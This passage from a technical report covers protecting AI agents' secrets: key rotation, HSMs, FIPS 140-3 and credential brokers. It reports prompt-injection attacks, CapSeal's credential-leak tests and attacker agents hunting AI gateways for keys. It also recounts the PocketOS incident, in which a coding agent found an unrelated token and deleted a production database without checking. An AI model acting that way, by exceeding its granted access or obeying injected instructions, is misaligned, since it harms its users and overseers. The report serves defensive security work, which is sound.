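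Rotating a master key means replacing it with a new one. With automatic rotation enabled, AWS does this once a year by default (*Enable automatic key rotation*), though customers can choose any interval from 90 days to seven years (AWS, 2024). The first and second rotations each add $1 a month to the price of the key, and later ones add nothing. At the default interval, the company therefore pays an extra $24 a year after the second rotation, whether it has 20,000 tokens or 20 million.

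Rotating the master key takes little work because the existing data and data keys stay as they are. AWS warns that rotation neither re-encrypts data nor replaces data keys, and that it does not help if somebody has stolen a data key. The service keeps the old master key so that it can still decrypt whatever that key encrypted. A token that the company refreshes every hour gets a new data key each time, so it moves to the new master key within an hour, but an API key that never changes could stay under the old one for a decade.

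The company can speed this up by having the KMS decrypt all 20,000 data keys and encrypt them again under the new master key. At 100 requests per second, that takes 200 seconds. But a thief who already had the old master key and a copy of the old database could still read every token in that copy. The company would have to replace the tokens, which could mean asking thousands of customers to reconnect their accounts. Regularly rotating a master key inside an HSM mostly serves to satisfy compliance rules. Replacing the tokens once a year matters more than rotating the master key every 90 days.

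**Why one key has a limit.** GCM combines each message with a stream of random-looking bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. If the same key and nonce encrypt two tokens, *P*₁ and *P*₂, the stream cancels out when an attacker combines the two ciphertexts:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Here ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. Each customer knows their own token, so one who obtained both ciphertexts could work out the other customer's token. A repeated nonce can also expose the subkey used to compute the authentication tags, which lets an attacker forge messages.

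With random 96-bit nonces, the probability that at least two of *n* messages share a nonce is roughly *n*² / 2⁹⁷. The US standards agency NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) gives a limit of 2³² messages per key, about 4.3 billion. The chance of a repeat at that limit is about 2⁻³³, or one in 8.6 billion. The risk grows with the square of *n*, so 2⁴⁰ messages would raise it to about one in 131,000.

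The company is far below this limit. Even if it used one key for all 20,000 tokens and refreshed each token hourly, it would encrypt 175 million messages a year and take more than 24 years to reach 2³². A system that encrypts a million messages a second would reach the limit in 72 minutes. NIST is revising *SP 800-38D* (2007), the standard that defines GCM, and has asked whether to add variants for such systems. One option would double the nonce size and allow 2⁶⁴ messages.

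Preuß Mattsson calculates in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that GCM with random nonces gives less than 128 bits of security when one key encrypts many messages. That is well below what the name "AES-256" suggests, but still far more than a thief could break at this scale. A faulty random number generator is a more likely danger. For example, a virtual machine restored from a snapshot could generate the same nonces again, which the calculation assumes never happens. Using a new data key for each token makes this much less of a concern, because each key then encrypts only one message.

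Atomic Object's *Encrypt Per-User Data with AWS Secrets Manager and KMS* proposes giving each user one data key that encrypts all of their secrets. When a user is deleted, deleting their key makes all of those secrets unreadable at once, even in old backups. The backups must not contain the key, so data keys have to be stored apart from the database. One stolen data key also exposes all of that user's secrets.

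### What an HSM adds

Hardware security modules (HSMs) range from boxes in a data centre to the YubiHSM 2, which is about the size of a fingernail and fits in a USB port. Each generates keys internally and uses them to encrypt, decrypt or sign whatever an authorized program sends. The more expensive ones erase their keys if they detect tampering. Few companies need to buy an HSM, since the large cloud providers keep master keys in their own and rent out access to these HSMs.

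If the master key is in an ordinary file on the vault's server, an attacker who breaks into that server can copy the key and the database, then decrypt everything elsewhere. If the key is in an HSM, the attacker has to keep access to the server and use the HSM to decrypt the data keys. At 100 requests per second, decrypting all 20,000 would take 200 seconds, so an HSM with no limits on its use delays the attacker by about three minutes.

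A hardware module is much more useful with a rate limit and an alarm. If the agent normally needs five tokens a second, the company could cap requests at ten a second. The same theft would then take over half an hour, and each request would leave a record. AWS lets customers set permissions on a master key and audit each use. Cutting off the attacker's access ends the theft, whereas an attacker who had copied the key could continue.

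An HSM can keep a signing key safe permanently because the other side never needs to see the key. When a server that accepts SSH logins sends a challenge, the HSM signs it, and the server checks the signature against a public key. But an outside company's API key must itself be sent in the header of each request, so an HSM storing it would have to release it as plain text every time. For the 20,000 tokens, the HSM therefore protects only the master key. Only the outside service can change this, for instance by accepting tokens bound to a private key.

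### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers often ask for an HSM with a FIPS 140-3 certificate. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, which can be hardware or software. Independent laboratories test each module, and a joint programme of NIST and Canada's cyber security agency reviews the results.

FIPS 140-3 has four levels, and the lowest requires little of hardware. For example, an entry in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) covers the Go programming language's cryptographic library, which is Level 1 software, and lists physical security as not applicable. The certificate runs until November 2031 and gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. Because "FIPS 140-3 validated" can describe a software library or a tamper-resistant box, a buyer who wants hardware protection has to ask which level a product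 was validated at.

The blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains that the certification laboratory tests whether one version of the module implements approved algorithms correctly and, from Level 2 upwards, whether the hardware resists or responds to tampering. The laboratory does not examine the application that calls the module or the rules about who may call it. Certified products have also had serious flaws, including one in some YubiKeys caused by self-tests the standard required. The post also repeats a sales engineer's claim that more than 90% of one vendor's customers turn FIPS mode off. This is hearsay, but an operator who needs the certificate for an audit should check that the HSM is running in the mode the certificate covers.

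*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that all remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, moved to a historical list on September 21, 2026. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* still supports buying and using those modules for existing systems, but US agencies should no longer choose them for new ones. This change did not weaken the modules' protection. According to Encryption Consulting, the new version, FIPS 140-3, keeps the four levels and adds tests at the higher ones for non-invasive attacks, such as measuring a device's power consumption to work out its keys.

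Getting a new certificate is slow. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on November 30, 2026, including three for the HSM behind AWS's key service and others from Thales, Entrust and IBM. A listed product may already have a certificate for an older version. A range of encrypted drives from SK hynix had been waiting since August 2025 for its review to begin. In June, Yubico (2026) announced a FIPS 140-3 certificate for the YubiHSM 2, so small buyers have at least one inexpensive option.

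Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026. Of these, 23 included quantum-resistant algorithms, and only six of those 23 were HSMs. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, needed about 19 months from releasing its quantum-resistant algorithms to getting a certificate that covered them. This matters for a signing key that has to last ten years, but it matters little for the stored tokens, because quantum computers threaten public-key methods much more than AES-256.

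An operator with no government customers and no auditor requiring the certificate can treat it as a sensible minimum for hardware and focus on controlling who can use the key.

### Security chips and protected memory

Many computers already contain something like a small HSM. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that can hold a key and use it only if the computer started with the expected software. This is very effective against someone who removes the disk and reads it in another machine. Apple's Secure Enclave does a similar job inside Apple's chips and can also require a fingerprint before it uses a key. That is useful for a person at a laptop, but not for an agent working overnight with nobody present. With either chip, malicious code running under an authorized account can usually request a signature or a decryption just as the real program does.

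In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a running program's memory so that neither the machine's administrator nor the cloud company that owns the machine can read it. The processor can also sign a statement of exactly which program it has loaded. A secrets manager can check this statement, a process called remote attestation, and release a secret only to that program.

TEEs therefore defend against the administrator, the attacker that the other options handle worst. They do not stop prompt injection, because an injected instruction can still reach an agent inside the TEE and make it send out a token stored there. It makes more sense to put only the secrets manager or a broker inside, because a small program that follows fixed rules can fail in far fewer ways. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from TEEs by measuring side effects such as timing or by tapping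 the connection between processor and memory, so an attacker with physical access may still succeed.

### The first secret

A secrets manager must verify the identity of any program that requests a secret. If the program identifies itself with a password, that password also has to be stored securely. Security engineers call this the first-secret problem, or "secret zero". For example, WorkOS's guide warns that environment variables and configuration files are not secure storage, but a few lines later its sample code opens the vault with an API key written into the source. A real developer would move the key elsewhere, usually to an environment variable.

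The developer is still better off than before, with one secret to guard instead of fifty and a log of its use, but that one secret may now unlock the other fifty.

There are several ways to avoid leaving a permanent password on the machine:

- **A person supplies it.** HashiCorp Vault does this by default when it restarts, and waits until several people have each entered part of a key. It is secure and slow, and no help at three in the morning if everyone is asleep.
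- **The deployment system hands over a single-use token.** The token expires within minutes and works once. If a thief uses it first, the real program's attempt fails, and the operator knows that something is wrong.
- **The platform vouches for the program.** A cloud company knows which machine it has started for which customer, so it can give that machine temporary credentials without any stored password. This is called workload identity.
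- **A chip vouches for the machine.** The program proves its identity with a key that the TPM does not release.

Workload identity is normally the best choice for an agent in the cloud. On a laptop, the keychain and the owner's login password serve the same purpose adequately.

All four identify a machine or a program, but they don't detect what the program is currently being used to do. If the agent runs under the same account as the program that opens the vault to fetch secrets, any code the agent writes has that program's identity too. That program should therefore run under a separate account or on a separate machine that the agent can't access.

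### The theft from 19,000 servers

A recent campaign, reported on December 1 in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026), shows what this means in practice. CloudSEK, the security company that uncovered the campaign, calls it a fully automated operation in its report *React2Keys*. The company worked from files it recovered from the attacker, including a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. CloudSEK sells monitoring for leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the attacker's own log is much better evidence than the usual vendor survey.

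The attacker used React2Shell, a year-old flaw in a popular framework for building websites. A fix was available, but the victims had not installed it. According to IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), the attacker's software checked six public logs of newly issued web certificates for new sites every three minutes, then sent a single request that made a vulnerable server run the attacker's code inside the live web application. The main run lasted from November 9 to 19, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026).

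So the attacker was code running as the same user from the very first moment. It collected secrets from these places:

- environment variables, which it searched for anything resembling a credential
- `.env` files, cloud credential files and SSH keys
- Kubernetes service-account tokens, which prove a program's identity inside a cluster of servers
- the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials to the machine
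- git repositories with their full history
- the victims' own databases, which it opened with the passwords it had just found

Encrypting the disks would have prevented none of this, because the servers were running. An encrypted `.env` file would have delayed the attacker only briefly, since the application needs the decryption key at startup and often gets it from an environment variable. Workload identity didn't protect the temporary credentials either. It kept passwords off the disk, but the attacker requested credentials from the metadata service the same way the application would. Those credentials expire, usually within hours, whereas a stolen database password can work for years.

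In one case, the attacker found a credential for the gateway to a secrets manager and took every secret in the vault. An HSM behind that vault would not have prevented this, because the request came with a valid credential and the HSM would have decrypted each data key as usual. Limiting the credential to the two or three secrets that the website used would have kept the rest from the attacker.

This single case does not show that vaults are either safe or useless. Neither IntelFusions nor ThreatRoundup breaks down the 50,000 credentials by where the attacker found them, and a secret may be stolen from somewhere other than where it is stored. Many companies keep a secret in a vault but have their deployment system copy it into an environment variable when the application starts. The attacker's log would then list that secret as an environment variable. Fetching the secret from the vault for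 each use would keep it out of the environment variables, but the attacker's code, running inside the application, could still have fetched it.

The attacker paid special attention to AI credentials. The software tested stolen keys against about ten language model providers. It also took Claude Code login tokens in order to run requests at the victims' expense. Servers that run agents are therefore attractive targets even if they hold no customer data.

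ThreatRoundup advises victims to replace every secret that the server could read, including anything in a secrets manager that the application could reach. Victims should replace all secrets kept in plain files or environment variables, because reading one normally leaves no trace. A secrets manager's log lists which secrets were fetched and when. The victim should replace those first, then the rest of what the application could open, because anything it fetched before the break-in may still have been in its memory.

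## Letting the agent use a secret without holding it

Attackers in the React2Shell campaign stole secrets that applications held in usable form. A credential broker avoids this by leaving only a useless placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, in the agent's sandbox and replacing it with the real secret when a request is on its way to the service.

### One request to GitHub and back

Suppose the developer at the online shop wants her agent to open a pull request in the `shop/website` repository. She has moved the GitHub token onto the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, and set the sandbox's `GH_TOKEN` variable to the placeholder. The steps below combine features of several real brokers.

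1. The agent's code prepares a POST request to `https://api.github.com/repos/shop/website/pulls` with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header. The sandbox's settings name the broker as its proxy, so the request goes there first.
2. The broker works out which sandbox is calling. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, a post from the AI company V7, describes a broker that gives each run a short-lived signed token stating which customer is running the agent and what that run may do. The agent can read this token, but it soon expires.
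3. The broker compares the host, method and path with its rules and refuses anything they don't list.
4. It removes any authorization header that the agent supplied. The placeholder is harmless, but an attacker might have given the agent a token for the attacker's own account. On a service whose addresses don't include an account name, the credential alone decides whose account receives the data.
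5. It adds the real token. The broker described in Docker's *Manage credentials* takes it from the operating system's keychain, or runs a command such as `gh auth token` on the host and keeps the result for 55 minutes.
6. It looks up GitHub's network address, opens its own encrypted connection and sends the request. simedw's broker refuses any name that leads to a private address, because otherwise an approved name could lead to an internal machine.
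7. It searches the response for the token, masks any copy it finds and passes the rest to the agent, which sees the number of its new pull request.

Code in the sandbox can ignore the proxy setting and connect directly, and simedw shows that this takes only a few lines of Python. The token would stay secret because the direct request would carry only the placeholder, but blocking the connection requires network controls.

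The rules for this one task might look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Host | Method and path | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bug report 42 | `api.github.com` | GET `/repos/shop/website/issues/42` | Allow |
| Download the code | `github.com` | GET `/shop/website.git/info/refs`, then POST `/shop/website.git/git-upload-pack` | Allow |
| Push a branch | `github.com` | The same GET, then POST `/shop/website.git/git-receive-pack` | Allow |
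| Open a pull request | `api.github.com` | POST `/repos/shop/website/pulls` | Allow |
| Make the repository public | `api.github.com` | PATCH `/repos/shop/website` | Refuse |
| Add a key for logging in over SSH | `api.github.com` | POST `/repos/shop/website/keys` | Refuse |
| Use the GraphQL query interface | `api.github.com` | POST `/graphql` | Refuse |
| Anything else | Any | Any | Refuse |

A request's HTTP method doesn't reliably indicate whether the request changes anything. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) includes a sample rule that allows only GET requests, but the rule would break cloning because git uses POST even to download.

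GraphQL is awkward because every query and change goes to the same address, so the broker can't tell a request to read an issue from a request to delete one without reading the body. GitHub's command-line tool uses this address for `gh pr create`, so the developer would have to tell the agent to call the REST API with `gh api` instead, or find a broker that understands GraphQL. A push also has its branch name in the body, so these rules can't keep the agent off the main branch, though GitHub's branch protection can.

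The SSH key is on the refused list because it would be a new credential. An attacker who got the agent to add one could log in without the broker, long after the agent had stopped. Signing in through OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program access to an account, also creates new credentials. When an agent does this, Docker's proxy replaces the tokens in the response with placeholders, unless whoever configured the agent has turned this off.

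### Reading encrypted requests

HTTPS encrypts a request with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Normally only the client and GitHub can decrypt it, and a proxy between them can read little more than the host's name. The proxy can't check a path or replace a header, so an injecting broker has to be one end of the encrypted connection.

To read and change encrypted requests, the broker sets up its own certificate authority (CA), which signs certificates that confirm websites' identities. The operator adds this CA to the sandbox's list of trusted CAs. When the agent's code connects to `api.github.com`, the broker creates and signs a certificate for that name and answers as though it were GitHub. It decrypts the request, checks and changes it, and sends it to the real GitHub over a second TLS connection. This technique is called a man-in-the-middle attack when an outsider uses it.

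The CA's private key is a new secret to protect, and a dangerous one, because anyone who copies it can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the CA. Using one CA for a whole company would be a poor choice. Cloudflare creates a separate, temporary CA for each sandbox and keeps the private key in a process outside the sandbox. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a similar arrangement, in which the CA exists only in memory.

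The broker also has to check GitHub's real certificate on the second connection. Otherwise, an impostor on the network could collect the real token. The broker can read everything the agent sends, including prompts and private code, so its logs need nearly as much protection as the secrets.

Programs look for trusted certificates in different places. simedw sets five environment variables to cover Python, Node.js, curl and others. If the operator misses one, some program fails with a certificate error, and the agent may respond by turning off certificate verification. That does little harm inside the sandbox, but the agent may write the same setting into the shop's website, which would then accept forged certificates.

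### What four designs let the agent ask for

A general injecting proxy, such as the one in Docker Sandboxes, requires the least from the agent. The proxy matches outgoing requests by domain and adds the authorization header, so git, `gh` and scripts the agent has just written all work unchanged. The agent can make any request that the service accepts. For GitHub, Docker adds the token on six domains, including `gist.github.com`, where people publish snippets of text. Docker's documented injection rules specify domains and headers but not methods or paths, so most of the limits in the table above have to come from the token's own permissions.

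GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents on GitHub's build machines, use a tool gateway. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent and the gateway run in separate containers, and that the gateway starts the MCP servers and is the only component with their tokens. The agent can't send GitHub an arbitrary web request with a token attached. It can only call the tools that the workflow's author has listed, such as those for reading an issue or searching code. It calls the gateway directly, so no TLS interception is necessary.

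The agent's tools can only read from GitHub. To open a pull request, the agent submits a proposal, which a component called SafeOutputs saves to a file. Nothing happens on GitHub until the agent has exited. Fixed filters then check that the workflow permits this kind of change, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a second AI agent without write access also looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the proposal passes, a separate job with permission for that type of change carries it out.

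The fixed filters are a more dependable check than the second agent. That agent uses the same AI engine as the first, with a different prompt, so text that deceives one may deceive the other. The staging also prevents an agent from opening a pull request, seeing the tests fail and correcting its work in the same run.

In public repositories, the gateway also hides from the model any text written by people who are not owners, members or collaborators. This would block the poisoned bug report described at the start of this report, but it would also block a stranger's honest bug report until a trusted reviewer approved it.

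Two details weaken the claim that the agent has no access to secrets. The agent needs compilers and other tools, so GitHub mounts the build machine's file system read-only and covers selected paths with empty folders. This works only if the list of covered paths is complete. GitHub also warns that the proxy holding the model provider's key does not authenticate callers inside the container, so any program there can use it to run up charges.

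Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps credentials in a vault behind a proxy. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier version in which the model's code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Now the loop that calls the model runs outside the container. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the proxy receives a token tied to that session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. Claude can request anything the connected tools offer, but each service needs an MCP server, and someone who stole a session token could presumably make the same calls until the session ended.

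Separating the parts also made the service faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may never use. The median wait for the first word of a response fell by roughly 60%.

Anthropic handles Git differently. It uses the repository's token to clone the code while setting up the sandbox, then wires the token into the local git remote so the agent can push without handling it. The post doesn't explain how this keeps the token out of `.git/config`, so anyone copying this pattern would need to check that file for the token.

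Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, propose the strictest design, in which the agent asks for a capability, meaning permission for one narrowly described kind of action. For a web request, the capability names the method, host and path, and also a schema, a description of the fields that the body may contain. If policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, which is a reference that works only in that session. To use it, the agent sends the handle and the contents of the request. The broker makes these checks in order:

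1. The session and the handle exist and belong together.
2. The request is new. It carries a rising sequence number, a value never used before and a timestamp, so an attacker can't record a valid request and send it again.
3. Nobody has revoked the handle, and it has not expired or used up its quota.
4. The policy still permits the action.
5. The host, path, size, headers and body fit the capability.

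The broker uses the secret only after that. This would solve the GraphQL problem, because a schema could permit only the change that opens a pull request. But somebody has to write a schema for every kind of request, and ordinary programs such as git aren't built to request a handle.

| Design | What the agent can ask for | Where the secret is | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Any web request to a matching domain | Keychain on the host | TLS interception; the token may allow far more than the task needs |
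| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Listed tools that read, and proposals to write | Separate gateway container | Writes wait until the agent exits |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Tools on connected MCP servers | Vault, reached through a proxy | Every service needs an MCP server |
| CapSeal | One described action at a time | Local broker | Schemas to write; ordinary programs need adapting |

For a coding agent on a laptop, the injecting proxy with a narrow token is probably the best compromise, because the agent uses too many different programs for the stricter designs. An agent that answers customers' emails with five fixed operations doesn't need to make general web requests, so a tool gateway would suit it better.

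### What the CapSeal test measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. Scripts carried out three kinds of task over both HTTP and SSH: a legitimate request, a prompt to reveal the credential, and a prompt to use it on a forbidden host, path or command.

| | Systems that gave the agent the secret | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leaked, HTTP | 100% | 0% |
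| Credential leaked, SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorized use, HTTP and SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The HTTP result is clear but unsurprising, because an agent can't reveal a key it never received. It mainly confirms that the prototype doesn't leak the key another way, such as in a response. Where the rate of unauthorized use was zero, the reported confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% matches 100 trials with no such use.

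The test doesn't show whether CapSeal prevents credential misuse or leaks over SSH, because neither happened even in the unprotected systems. A useful test would need attacks that succeed against those systems.

CapSeal added little delay. The median HTTP request took 0.160 ms directly and 0.309 ms through CapSeal, which is 0.149 ms longer, and SSH commands took 0.208 ms longer. Each figure comes from 500 requests to a server on the same machine, so the HTTP time nearly doubled only because there was no real network. The same delay would add 0.15% to a request that takes 100 ms over the internet.

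Jin and colleagues also found CapSeal faster than two rival designs, but they tested simplified versions of those designs that they had rebuilt. The direct requests took 0.160 ms, each on a new connection, so they were almost certainly unencrypted. A proxy that intercepts TLS has to set up two encrypted connections for each new one the agent opens, so its delay will be longer.

### Where brokers fail

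**Redirects.** A service can answer a request by sending the client to another address. GitHub does this when a program downloads a build log, which is stored on a separate host. If the broker follows the redirect and keeps its headers, it sends the token to the second host. Many web libraries drop the `Authorization` header when the host changes but often keep custom headers such as `x-api-key`. The safe approach is for the broker to return the redirect to the agent. The agent then makes a new request with the placeholder, and the broker checks that request from scratch.

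Some services tell the client which host to log in to, which creates the same danger. A private registry of container images, for example, may direct the client to a separate login server. Apart from the registry's own host and a few built-in exceptions, Docker sends the credential only to an HTTPS address whose exact host and path the user has approved. It refuses even if the path has an extra slash at the end.

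Some services repeat the request they received, so an error message may include the request's headers, with the real token among them. Docker's proxy searches each response for the secret in its original form and in three common encodings. It also refuses to pass on partial responses, which stops an attacker from fetching half of the secret at a time. But the filter covers only what Docker calls custom secrets, so it doesn't protect a token stored under the built-in GitHub service. Docker acknowledges that the filter would also miss a secret that a service splits across fields or sends over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. A broker should therefore never add credentials for a service if an attacker can make that service repeat arbitrary requests in its responses.

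**Loose host matching** can send a secret to the wrong server. A rule that accepts any name ending in `github.com` also accepts `evilgithub.com`, and one that accepts any name containing `github.com` also accepts `github.com.evil.example`. Wildcards are safe only if one trusted owner controls every name they match. A client can also connect to one server and write another's name in the request's `Host` header. simedw's sample code uses a property of the mitmproxy proxy that prefers this header, so on its own the code could add the key to a request bound for the wrong server. simedw's broker also checks the destination when the connection opens, which prevents this unless an attacker controls one of the approved hosts. A broker should use the server it actually connects to when deciding whether to allow the connection and whether to add the key.

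Amazon's cloud and some others use **signed requests**, so they never receive the secret. The client uses the secret to compute a signature over the method, path, headers and body, and the service checks the signature. Just replacing a placeholder key with the real one doesn't work, because the agent's program has already signed the request with the placeholder. The gateway described in Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* replaces the credentials and recalculates the signature, which can require holding a large upload until the whole body has arrived.

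Signing also has an advantage. Amazon's method first derives a temporary key *k* from the secret, using a keyed hash called HMAC:

*k* = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date), region), service), "aws4_request")

The client signs with *k*, which works only for that date, region and service. A vault could give the broker *k* each day without releasing the permanent secret.

**SSH.** An HTTP proxy can't add a key to an SSH login because SSH has its own encryption. Docker instead forwards the host's ssh-agent. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask ssh-agent for signatures and log in wherever those keys work, if the network policy allows the connection. Forwarding is on by default, though newer sandbox configurations have to request it. It would have made the developer's forgotten key to the old reporting server available to the sandbox. She can turn forwarding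 off and use git over HTTPS, where the token rules apply.

CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself instead of letting the agent request signatures. It runs the command only after checking the host, user and command template, and it confirms the server's identity against a stored key. In the published example, the broker allows at most three arguments and returns at most 2,048 bytes of output. This gives far better control, but the agent can't work interactively on the remote machine.

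**Databases.** Database logins use their own protocols too, and simedw's broker doesn't permit them. This is a serious gap because Apiiro found many database passwords in saved approvals. One remedy is a proxy that uses the database's protocol, accepts a placeholder password from the agent and logs in with the real one. Another is a tool that runs a few prewritten queries. The tool is safer, because an agent that can write any query can also delete a table.

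**Clients that reject the broker's certificate.** Some programs accept only a particular certificate for their service, a practice called pinning. They reject the broker's certificate even if the sandbox trusts the broker's CA. The operator can let such a program connect without interception, but then the broker can't add a credential. Using a different client or a tool that runs outside the sandbox is better than putting the real token in the sandbox, where every other program can read it.

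### Misuse through the broker

The most obvious objection is that a broker doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. GitHub concedes this about its own design and gives the example of an agent that floods a repository with pointless issues. An agent may also push a change to the file that controls what GitHub's build machines run. The broker would treat this as an ordinary push to the right repository, and an attacker's code could then run on those machines with whatever secrets the build has.

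A broker still limits the attacker to requests that fit its rules, and it can record each one. Staged writes add protection because the filters check all the proposed changes together before any takes effect. Neither measure catches a harmful request that looks like normal work, such as a pull request in a public repository with a customer's details in its description.

Anthropic considers a narrow token in the sandbox insufficient, because narrow scoping relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. This is a good reason to keep the token out of the sandbox, but it doesn't justify giving the token broader permissions. If the broker's rules contain a mistake like the host-matching errors above, those permissions are the only limit left.

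### Many keys in one place

The other serious objection is that a broker collects secrets that would otherwise be scattered over many machines. Attackers have noticed this and have so far mainly targeted AI gateways, which are programs that an operator runs between its own applications and several model providers. A gateway holds the providers' keys and adds them to requests, so it is a credential broker for models. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway.

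In November 2026, Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, reported on attackers who ran AI agents with ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing. Between October 3 and November 5, some of these agents sent requests to Amazon decoy servers posing as model services. The requests included the agents' working memory. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), this memory showed that the agents searched the internet for LiteLLM, One API, Dify and similar programs, extracted the provider keys, tested them and added the working ones to a pool, which was then used to run the models that searched for more keys.

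The agents ranked a possible target as level 1, a key that made a working call as level 2, and a measurable gain, such as a spendable balance, as level 3. They put little value on keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because other thieves would have used them up. An operator who discovers a leak therefore has little time to respond.

Most of the methods were simple, such as exploiting unfinished installations, management pages without a login, and default passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key. A login bypass affected One API and related projects, and no fixed version had been named as of November 17.

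Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes from decoys, not from victims' investigations. The records mention hundreds of targets, but being targeted doesn't mean having keys stolen, and an agent's notes on its own success may be wrong. The wider threat is better documented. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

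Attackers have also broken into real gateways. Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on a LiteLLM gateway and says such systems attract attackers because they bring together credentials, data access and permission to run code. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) covers a machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" that had access to Amazon's hosted models. The intruders used it to mine cryptocurrency, so they may not have realized that it had this access. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that other attackers know the software well enough to adapt their tools to each service's internals, and that they steal credentials from memory.

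These attacks are a strong reason not to put a broker on the public internet, but a much weaker reason to avoid brokers altogether. Docker's proxy runs on the user's own machine, and CapSeal accepts only local connections. On the shop developer's laptop, a broker would hold a few keys that were already there. Digital Matters advises operators to keep gateways off the internet or require a login for every part of them, to change all default passwords, and to give each application its own key with a budget. If a gateway was ever reachable with weak settings, operators should immediately replace the provider keys behind it.

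The malicious code in the LiteLLM supply-chain compromise of 2026 arrived as a software update, so keeping a gateway private would not have prevented it. According to daily.dev's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of a package downloaded 3.4 million times a day. The group got in through a compromised component of Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious versions searched for more than 50 types of secret, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and model keys. They also carried tools for spreading through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor that contacted the attackers every 50 minutes.

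The same code could have come in any popular package and would have stolen secrets from a developer's laptop just as easily, but it would find the most secrets on a gateway. A broker should therefore be a small program with few outside components, and its operator should pin the exact version of each one and wait several days before installing routine updates. Because the broker only needs to contact the services it works with, the network can block all its other connections, including a backdoor's attempts to reach the attacker.

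The company with 20,000 customer tokens can also have its broker fetch each token from the vault when a request arrives, so the broker doesn't need to store them all. If the vault checks the session itself instead of trusting the broker, an attacker who controls the broker can get tokens only for customers with open sessions. With 50 sessions open, the attacker can get 50 tokens at first and more as other customers start sessions, which gives the company some time to notice the attack.

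A shared broker can also stop every agent at once if it breaks. By default, Linux can take about two hours to detect that a connection has died silently, and the agent waits until then. simedw set the broker to test a connection after five seconds of silence and close it after three failed tests, three seconds apart, so the agent gets an error after about 14 seconds.

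## Issuing narrow, short-lived tokens

A broker can't control a token that somebody has left in a file, so the damage depends on what the token permits. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, learned that one of its tokens permitted far more than its founder had known.

### The PocketOS deletion

AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, the copy of the system used for testing, it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. That required a Railway token, so the agent searched for one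 and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

The agent called `volumeDelete` in a single request to Railway's API, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and nine seconds later the database and its volume backups were gone. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

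When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake when asked. The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands, but that rule mentions git commands, and the deletion was a request to a hosting company.

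Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the sequence of events but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token is effectively root, meaning it can do anything. He says Railway already offered narrower tokens and that this one had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

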